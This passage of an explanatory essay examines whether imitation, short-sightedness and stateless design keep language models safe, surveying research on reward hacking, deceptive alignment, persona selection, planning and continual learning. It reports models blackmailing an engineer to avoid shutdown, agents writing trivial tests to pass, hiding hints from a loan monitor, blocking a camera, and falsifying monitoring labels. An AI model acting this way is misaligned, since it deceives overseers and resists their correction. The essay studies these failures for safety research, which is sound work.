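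People imitate differently from pretrained models. Hearing a sentence produces expectations about sounds, but speaking one takes commands to the mouth and throat, and the brain has no simple way to convert those expectations into commands. People also copy selectively, partly based on whom they admire, while a pretrained model needs no such motive. In Byrnes's example, a person may take up skateboarding because somebody they admire does it, and avoid it if somebody they despise does.

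As a result, a model learns people's habits along with their skills. A reply on a programming forum contains both a fix for the code and an example of how an expert treats a stranger, and a network that learns to produce the reply learns both. Most people who act kindly are not doing so as part of a scheme, so a model that copies their kindness will mostly copy kindness that lasts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, so human conduct matters only as information. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if the observer likes ice cream, but would feel no urge to queue just because Ahmed does. Similarly, a system built by RL alone would learn when kindness is useful, but would not be kind merely because people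 are.

In his 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes turns this into a general claim. An AI that does impressive things must somehow find the right actions, and he sees only two ways that work in practice: copying skilled people, or searching for actions that bring about a result it wants. The search is ruthless by default. Under it, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because only lies that somebody detects can be penalized.

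A commenter on the essay objected that a model which begins as an imitator might become much better at pursuing results while keeping human-like aims. Byrnes answered that if a system kept learning indefinitely, the influence of pretraining would be diluted until success at reaching results determined everything. That may be right over a very long run, but it leaves open how quickly the dilution happens, which is what matters for the models companies are building now.

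### Byrnes's three stages

Byrnes uses three pie charts, which he calls oversimplified, to show the changes so far. Each divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as rambling or bad temper. He gives no sizes for the slices, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that after pretraining, 45% of a model's behaviour is lasting niceness, 5% is treacherous niceness, and 50% is everything else, such as rambling and bad temper. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards nice answers. This removes most of the other behaviour, but raters see only the nice part of a treacherous pattern, so both kinds of niceness grow in proportion. The shares might become 81%, 9% and 10%. The model seems much nicer, but the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness is still nine to one.

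Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems with checkable answers, increases the treacherous share at the expense of the other two because it rewards success by any means the checker fails to catch. Developers can limit the damage by fixing faulty checkers. Byrnes thinks the remaining damage is a tradeoff for competence, and he doesn't know whether developers can eliminate it.

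He has little evidence for this third stage beyond the general argument about RL and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Lying to pass a test is also very different from waiting for a chance to betray someone, yet both are in the same slice of the chart. The explanation of why human feedback does not change the ratio is stronger, because it requires only that the people giving scores cannot see what a model would do in other situations.

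### Counting where the skill comes from

Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current model's competence to imitation, and supports this with an example that he calls somewhat made-up. A user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer rises with each stage of training, and one can measure the contribution of each stage in bits, where every doubling of the chance counts as one bit:

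bits added = log<sub>2</sub>(chance after the stage ÷ chance before it).

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10<sup>−50</sup> | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. He states 99%, but the difference doesn't matter because the inputs are guesses.

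The calculation measures how far each training stage narrows a network's possible outputs towards a correct proof. Much of this narrowing is basic, because a network with random weights produces gibberish and pretraining has to teach it spelling, grammar and notation before it can get any proof right. It makes sense that this takes most of the bits.

Changing what a model is trying to do takes far fewer bits. A pretrained model given a faulty checker might solve the problem honestly 99% of the time and cheat 1% of the time. Training that reverses those figures multiplies the chance of cheating by 99, which is 6.6 bits. The two kinds of RL in the example together supply 8.2 bits. So a model could get 95% of its skill from human writing, and the training that supplied the other 5% could still change it from mostly honest to mostly cheating.

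Even for skill, a small share can be decisive. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right one time in ten will finish the whole task about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it has added only about three bits per step, but the model now finishes the task 36% of the time.

Another reason Byrnes thinks of RL as selecting among existing habits instead of building new ones is that it changes the weights much less than pretraining does. RL from human feedback often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. RLVR uses a lot of computing power, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts and relatively little into updating weights. He adds that this could change if RLVR grows enough, and that people should then worry more about deception by language models.

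### How later training selects a character

If RL mainly selects among existing habits, it matters which ones it selects. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They present the idea as a synthesis of earlier work, including that of Shanahan and colleagues.

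Their most striking evidence is that training a model on one narrow fault can change its behavior more widely. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A person who slips security holes into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

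Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger in models with this spreading fault, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. The training seems to have strengthened a representation of such characters that the network had already learned.

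This suggests a second way for RL to do damage. In Byrnes's account, RL wears away the human pattern, whereas in the persona account the pattern stays but a badly designed reward selects a worse human character. A model rewarded for exploiting a faulty checker may become more like a person who cheats, including that person's other vices. If the implied character is the problem, developers can help by telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. This would do little if the model has simply learned to get the score by any available means.

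Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and one of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of simulator theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads would mean answering an easy probability question, and tails would mean writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water. Although the model was continuing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. A neutral simulator would not favour the outcome the Assistant prefers. Later training had either changed the predictions themselves or let the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes for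 other speakers.

A system could also have a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then be trying to keep the user online, even though each character was sincere and had no such aim.

### Retraining Claude's expectations about AI

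An imitator can also misbehave because of what it imitates. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies faced invented dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and some models did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated where this behavior came from in Claude 4 and how to remove it.

Researchers considered three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour in the dilemmas: the safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other skills had spilled over, or the safety training had left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap. Most of the safety training was ordinary chat, but the dilemmas involved an AI acting alone with tools. In that unfamiliar setting, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to do what AIs in such stories do. It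 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4:

- Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- When the AI in those examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1%.
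- A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, did equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

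These results fit the persona account well. Stories about fictional machines changed how a model behaved in an office drama it had never seen, which is hard to explain unless the model was drawing on a general idea of what an AI is like. The results also show that a model's character can change while the network design stays the same. A modest amount of new text improved it considerably, and worse text could presumably degrade it.

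The improvements lasted through a further round of RL, but that round used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the stories. It therefore doesn't answer Byrnes, whose concern is RL that rewards results. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards when its training encourages that. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found ways to reduce several kinds of bad behaviour in other models. Neither study tested whether its gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks, which is the experiment that would do most to settle the matter.

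### How far RL has weakened the resemblance

The human-like character of today's models comes mainly from their training data, and so far much of it has survived reinforcement learning. The internal patterns that represent concepts mostly carry over from the pretrained network to the finished model, and one study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of them were new. Outside the chat format, a finished model still behaves much like a plain predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that their account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

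The reassurance people drew from this character has weakened more than the character itself. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' pursuit of a passing score probably came from RL, and a habit of cooperation learned from human writing probably helped that behavior spread. In July 2026, Anthropic described further cases of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. These cases show that a model can't be trusted to behave decently just because it imitates mostly decent people, though they don't show how much of the fault lies with RL and how much with the characters the models had learned.

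A developer could weaken the resemblance further without changing the architecture, by using more RL on results, particularly in settings where human writing offers little guidance. Marks and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. They expect that much larger amounts of later training will give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona, but they also see an opposing effect. New models learn from text about earlier chatbots, which gives them a ready-made idea of an AI assistant to build on, and to that extent they imitate a character that is not a person.

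## The claim that language models are short-sighted

People who describe language models as imitators often describe them as short-sighted too, because a model writes one token at a time. But this doesn't show that a model can't work towards something further off, since a typist who plans ahead also presses one key at a time. A more careful argument is that if training only ever scores the next step, a system gains nothing by giving up an advantage now for a larger one later, which a scheme against its developers would usually require.

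AI researchers call this kind of short-sightedness myopia, and they use the word for three different things:

- Myopic training scores each step alone, whatever happens afterwards.
- Myopic computation works out the current step and prepares nothing for later ones.
- Myopic behaviour ignores the later consequences of an action.

Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a pupil whose teacher marks each line of a proof separately may still work out the whole proof before writing anything, and a smoker may light another cigarette despite knowing the harm it will do.

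### The argument that a myopic system would not deceive

The safety argument owes much to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who suggested in the early 2020s that developers might make advanced AI myopic on purpose. His main worry was deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue some other aim once people stop correcting it. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, contains the parts of the argument. Put in order, they are:

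1. A deceptively aligned system gives up something it values now in order to get more of it later.
2. A system whose thinking is myopic never makes that trade.
3. Such a system will therefore not be deceptively aligned.
4. Developers can build capable systems whose thinking is myopic, for example by training them to imitate people one step at a time.

Anyone who draws comfort from today's language models has to add that current training already does this and that later training will too.

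The post tests the second premise with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. Not pressing corresponds to deception, because the agent gives up a reward now to be better off later, so the designers want an agent that always presses. A myopic agent seems certain to do so.

But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor in the last episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, the predecessor presumably pressed too, and the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, the predecessor presumably refrained, and it gets 0. So refraining is better even for an agent that cares only about the current episode. In another version, the penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. Pressing then gains it 1 point, but the expected penalty is 10 points times the probability that it is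 past step 1,000, so it refrains whenever that probability is above 10%. A commenter on the post expects current RL to train agents out of cooperating with their predecessors, but considers the uncertain agent a real concern.

The fourth premise has a simpler weakness. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, myopic training may not produce myopic thinking, and nobody has precisely defined myopic thinking. This weakness matters more for existing models than the puzzles about buttons do, because researchers can check which behavior training rewards and examine the resulting network.

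### What pretraining rewards

For a text made up of the tokens x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, pretraining adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −[log p(x<sub>1</sub>) + log p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) + … + log p(x<sub>n</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n−1</sub>)].

Each term is a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if the network assigned that token a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it assigned 25%.

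The text is fixed before training starts, so a network's predictions don't change what comes next in it. If the network predicts "cat" where the document has "dog", it is penalized and then has to predict what follows "dog". *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, calls such training "consequence-blind". It adds that this is no longer true when developers train models on AI-generated text, because a model's outputs can then affect later training data.

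Consequence-blind training can still reward a network for preparing ahead. In a transformer, attention lets the computation at each position read internal results from all the earlier positions. The penalty at the fiftieth token therefore depends partly on what the network computed at the tenth. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by imagining that each position *i* has its own weights θ<sub>i</sub>, though in practice all positions share the same ones. The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the weights, is then

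Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j ≥ i</sub> (gradient of the loss at position *j* with respect to θ<sub>i</sub>).

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction of the next token, while those with *j* > *i* change what the network computes at one position so that it predicts better at a later one.

Suppose a network has the capacity for one more calculation at some position. That calculation could reduce the loss at that position by 0.1 bits, or it could reduce the loss twenty tokens later by 0.4 bits. Training minimizes the total loss across positions, so it favors the second calculation, even though this leaves the next prediction slightly worse than it could be. One commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* attributes this trade-off to limited capacity, since a network with unlimited capacity could do both.

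So even pretraining isn't strictly myopic. It rewards a network for preparing for later text, but not for influencing that text.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

RL does reward influence. The model's own outputs now determine what happens next, and its score depends on where they lead. The usual objective is to maximise the expected value of

r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …,

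where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t* and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward is left and the objective is myopic.

Consider a choice between two options:

| Option | Reward now | Reward later | Value if only the present counts (γ = 0) | Value over the whole task (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
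| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A myopic learner picks A, while an ordinary RL learner picks B whenever its discount factor γ is greater than one third, because A is worth 1 and B is worth 3γ.

When a language model trains on mathematics problems with checkable answers, much of the working it writes resembles option B. A line that double-checks an earlier calculation brings no immediate reward, and helps only by making a correct final answer more likely. The ExploitGym agents' efforts to disguise their cheating were similar, since they could help only later, if the scorer looked.

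However, RL does not remove every kind of myopia. Hubinger distinguishes per-step myopia from per-episode myopia, in which a system cares about its whole current task but nothing after it. A model trained on many separate tasks gets no direct reward for doing worse on one to do better on another. Part of the reassuring argument therefore still holds, because deceptive alignment, as Hubinger described it, involves behaving well in training for the sake of something after training.

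That protection weakens as tasks get longer. An agent with a week-long assignment can mislead its supervisor on Monday and benefit on Friday, within one episode. A system may also plan further ahead than the period over which it was scored, though its ability to act on aims that extend beyond a session depends partly on its memory.

### Early tests for planning inside networks

Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much preparation pretraining produces. They compared two explanations for why a network's internal numbers contain information about later text. Under "pre-caching", the network computes things it doesn't need for the next token because they will help with later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the next token, which also turns out to be useful later. To distinguish between the two, they trained some networks with all the *j* > *i* terms removed, so that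 no learning signal passed from later tokens back to earlier computation.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small transformer received a random number, which it usually just had to repeat. Occasionally it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers, which is hard to do all at once but easy if the network has computed each sine as the number arrived. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, so that any given sine had about a 10% chance of ever being needed. Its error was 0.096. The myopically trained network had an error of 1.10, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

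Preparation made little difference on ordinary English. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the preceding text. Breadcrumbs explained most of what GPT-2 did. In a second set of models, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

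A year later, researchers at Anthropic found that a larger model had planned a specific word in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line about hunger being "a powerful habit", so the pattern affected both the last word and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a pattern for a word of their choice, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

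### How far ahead newer models plan

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same thing in 23 models that anybody can download, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They altered a model's internal numbers at a single position near the end of a couplet's first line, to push the model towards a different rhyme. Nearly all the models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all. After a line about a bird's wing, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the change, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards words like "light".

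*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning. Under its definition, a network plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes the network to write both that word and a context that suits it. The simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and did worse when the researchers switched off its representation of the coming word.

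Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets than Maar and colleagues did. They could often change the rhyme, but the altered line led into the new rhyme no better than the original had. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, had the model finish what was left, and counted it as a sign of planning if the model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen asked whether changing the plan produced wording that fitted it better. On their measure, planning several tokens ahead is rare even in models with 14 billion parameters, but it increases with size, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

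A network can also contain information about upcoming text without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal numbers of three model families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it when writing. Some apparent foresight may also reflect how predictable text is. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict the types of upcoming events, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but programs that saw only the story so far did about as well, except for the very next event.

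How far a network looks ahead also depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks trained on next-token prediction prepared mainly for the next few tokens on some artificial tasks, but held information about much later tokens when the task required it. Games reward looking ahead more directly, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found evidence of it in game-playing networks. A chess network represented good moves up to three turns ahead, and a network that solves box-pushing puzzles encoded the sequence of pushes it would need.

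### Agents that foresee more than they act on

Far-sighted computation doesn't always lead to far-sighted behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to find a way through a small grid with hidden obstacles and to buy a product on a simulated shopping site. The models often went back and forth between the same squares or pages. The researchers then trained probes to read off how good each available action was in the long run.

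In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model. The probe missed a best move that the model chose in less than 2%. This suggests that the models had much of the information they needed and failed to use it, although a probe can combine scattered signals in ways the network never does. Luo and colleagues found stronger evidence by shifting one model's internal numbers in a direction that normally accompanies better actions. Its average score on the shopping task rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

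A model that behaves short-sightedly may therefore be closer to behaving far-sightedly than it looks. If the model already has the information, further training only has to connect it to the choice of action, which is easier than teaching foresight from scratch. Outcome-based RL rewards the model for making that connection.

### Restoring short-sightedness on purpose

If RL makes models far-sighted, a developer could try to make them short-sighted again. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses several steps to earn a high score in a way its designers would not want. For instance, an early step might make the later scoring unreliable.

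MONA trains each action only on the reward that arrives immediately. By itself this would produce an agent that always picks option A. So an overseer also looks at each action and adds an approval score for how useful it seems likely to be later:

MONA reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

In the earlier example, an overseer who understands why B will lead to a good result might give it an approval score of 2.5. Since A scores only 1, even a learner that considers only the present picks B. If B works through a trick that the overseer doesn't understand, the overseer gives it no approval and the learner picks A. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

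Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings:

- **Programming.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary RL it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for example tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed. With MONA its measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
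- **Loan decisions.** The same kind of model summarised an application, leaving out one detail that it was not supposed to use, and then made a decision from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the detail. With ordinary RL the model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary, which the monitor missed. With MONA it did not.
- **Moving boxes.** A simple simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Ordinary RL found that the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

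In the box task, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Longer horizons made the camera trick more likely, but when the overseer's approval was unreliable, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all.

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good strategies along with bad ones. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match where it played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved that move, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they considered the dangers of those systems limited. That judgement seems less sound now that the ExploitGym agents have cheated in many coordinated steps.

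MONA also has gaps. It doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers. The approval must also come from the overseer's own judgement. When the researchers instead based approval on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model had finished the task, the hidden hints in the loan summaries came back. MONA also removes only the reward for learning new schemes, and a model may already have acquired some outside this training.

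### What sets a model's horizon

MONA's two language-model tests come close to a controlled experiment on where short-sightedness comes from. Both conditions used the same transformer and the same feedback, but only one let a reward for the later step train the earlier step. The model learned schemes that spanned both steps only in that condition. Wu and colleagues' experiments also kept the network's design fixed, and changing which learning signals reached the network changed what it prepared for.

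Network size seems to matter as well as the training objective, since the studies of rhyme suggest that larger networks prepare further ahead under the same objective. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the objective also explains why they found so little planning. In pretraining, a network that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is then given the correct "an", so its mistake doesn't affect the text it continues from. In RL on its own outputs, the mistake stays in the text, which should favor planning more strongly.

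The claim that language models are short-sighted was roughly right about the small pretrained models of 2019. Laboratories weakened it when they began training transformers on the results of whole tasks, so the claim can fail without a new architecture. They could reverse part of that change in training with methods like MONA, but their models would score lower on the long tasks for which customers want agents.

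## The claim that language models have no lasting goals

An agent can plan well within a task and still pose little long-term danger if its aims disappear when the task ends. Many people think language models are like this. A model's weights stay fixed after training. Each conversation starts without any record of earlier ones, and the network computes nothing until a program sends it text. A scheme to gain power over several months would have to be stored from one day to the next, and such a network seems to have no way to store it. Heylighen's dismissal of selfish AI relies partly on these facts.

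The argument claims that language models have no memory, do not learn from use, and have no stable preferences. All three claims must be true for the argument to work, because memory, learning or stable preferences could each sustain a goal alone. For example, a miser who forgot everything overnight would still want money the next morning if his preferences stayed the same.

These properties also have different causes. Whether a model has a memory depends on deployment, since scaffolding can add one. Whether it learns from use depends mainly on how networks learn, so this property is the closest of the three to a fact about architecture. Whether it has stable preferences depends on training.

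### How a stateless network can keep a goal

A transformer's output depends only on its weights and the text it receives. Engineers call such a network stateless, because nothing from one run stays in it for the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because software sends it the whole exchange again with every new message. The context window, the largest amount of text a model can process at once, limits how long this can continue. For longer jobs, developers let agents save notes to files. When the window is nearly full, software can also have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary.

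Suppose a company uses a language model to manage a share portfolio:

1. On Monday, an employee saves the instruction "keep the fund's carbon emissions as low as possible" in a file. The model reads it, sells half of the fund's oil shares and adds a note: "Sell the rest when the price goes above $40."
2. The session ends. The network's weights are exactly what they were on Sunday.
3. On Thursday, a timer starts a new session on another machine. The software sends the model the file, followed by the day's prices. Oil shares are at $41, so the model sells the rest.

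Thursday's sale makes sense only as part of Monday's plan. On Tuesday and Wednesday, that plan was stored in the file, not in any part of the network. If somebody had deleted the file, the model would have had no reason to sell. If the company had switched to another supplier's model on Wednesday, the new one could have read the file and carried on, much as a night nurse continues a treatment from the patient's chart. Models act only when called, but a program such as the timer can call one every minute for a year.

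The network, its files and the software that runs it can together have a lasting goal, even if the network alone has none. People can read, correct or delete a goal stored in a file much more easily than one stored in weights. But they have to know where the files are, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident left their files on an unauthorised message board.

### Why models do not learn from use

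Notes can record that a customer prefers short emails, but they can't replace every kind of learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview from the investment firm Sequoia, the AI researcher Khurram Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn to walk by watching their feet. Javed wants AI systems that can adapt this much, which would mean changing their weights during use.

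The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it has already learned. A toy network with three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows how this happens. Its answer to one question is *a* + *b*, which should equal 2, and its answer to another is *a* + *c*, which should equal 3. At first *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, so the first answer is right and the second is wrong. Training on the second question alone raises *a* and *c* equally, until *a* = 2 and *c* = 1. The second answer is now right, but the first has changed from 2 to 3.

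A model that learned from one person's work would get its examples one at a time. Javed says that updating a whole network on such a stream destroys its earlier knowledge. Developers normally avoid this loss by training on large mixed batches of examples.

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of RL and started the company Oak Lab with Javed, calls forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size, which sets how far a new example can move that weight, and to have the network learn these step sizes too. In the toy network, if *a* barely moves, *c* rises to 2 instead and the network gets both answers right.

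The other part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which Sutton's group published in Nature. An ordinary network has random weights only at the start, and training gradually reduces that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding units with new random weights, and further training shows which of them are useful. Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to an existing model, and thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

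Letting each customer's model learn separately would also be expensive. One copy of a model's weights can serve many customers, but separate learning would require a copy for each. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, so copies for a million customers would take up a million terabytes. Companies could avoid most of this storage by training only a small set of extra weights for each customer, but Sutton wants networks to keep forming new concepts as they do in their original training. Companies also test models before release, and they would need to repeat those tests as the weights changed.

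A few commercial products learn from use in a limited way. Javed names Tab, which completes code in Cursor's programming editor, and thinks Cursor's Composer is another. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users, then updates the weights in one batch. This works, but no user can teach the model something for their own purposes, so it is closer to frequent retraining than to an employee learning on the job.

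Other companies are now working on continual learning. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (September 2026) reports that a Chinese team called Mind Lab has entered the field with its own model and wants to make training a model as simple as using one. Sutton hopes that Oak Lab will have a far better method of continual learning within a couple of years.

### Sutton's case that this is a basic limit

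Sutton thinks it is a fundamental flaw that language models don't learn while they are being used. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him to explain why in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025.

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He says that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't influence anything. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so a model in use has no standard for correcting itself. It needs such a standard because the world contains far more than anyone could put into a training set, including details like the habits of a particular client. Sutton and Javed call this the "big world hypothesis".

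Patel objected that models do correct themselves, since a model can write that its approach to a problem was wrong and try another. He also thought that a model which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes a different reply, that continual learning can be a property of a whole system even if the language model inside it never changes.

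Sutton's argument is stronger for skills than for goals. A system that can't update its weights may well be slow to learn an unfamiliar job. But RL gives a model a standard of success during training, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept applying one for days. The portfolio manager also didn't need to learn anything new to complete its plan.

Sutton thinks language models are a dead end because they lack goals, and Oak Lab intends to build agents that have goals and never stop learning. If he is right about which systems will succeed, the more capable systems of the future will have goals. The carry-over premise then fails, and his view of language models is less reassuring about those systems.

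### What open-ended learning would do to safety tests

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that AI would be much harder to keep safe if it kept updating its weights as it ran. Science advances because people come up with ideas, discard the ones that fail and build on the rest. Language models can do some of this within a context window, but only training changes their permanent knowledge. Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to change its weights constantly as it works things out, so that "it becomes a different AI as you run it". It would discover new options and come to think about its surroundings differently, so any good intentions it had might not last.

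A safety test could quickly go out of date if the system keeps updating after it. If, for illustration, each update had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault after 1,000 updates would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A system that updated itself after every task might reach 1,000 updates within weeks.

Spot checks would be less useful too. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. A weaker but trusted AI supervising it could not judge a single decision in isolation, because each depends on everything the first AI has learned. Checking 0.1% of the decisions would take almost as much work as repeating the whole project. The weaker AI would also have to learn the same new ideas, which might change its motives.

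Sutton has a related worry that if a digital mind sent out copies of itself to learn different things and then absorbed what they learned, that knowledge might take over the original mind.

Byrnes does see one advantage in continual learning. A frozen model may keep misapplying what it learned in training to new situations. If learning continues, the reward signal can correct the AI as soon as it acts in such a situation. This correction comes too late for irreversible actions, such as the AI permanently editing its own reward signal. It also fails if the AI deliberately avoids an experience that would change it, as a person might avoid an addictive drug. And it brings the AI closer only to what the reward signal measures, which may differ from what its designers wanted.

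### Whether models have consistent preferences

If a model has no files and its weights don't change, any preference that lasts from one conversation to the next must be in the weights. Researchers can look for such a preference by asking the same model many questions in separate conversations and checking whether the answers are consistent.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated each question with the order reversed. They then gave each event an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, choosing the values that best fitted the answers under the formula

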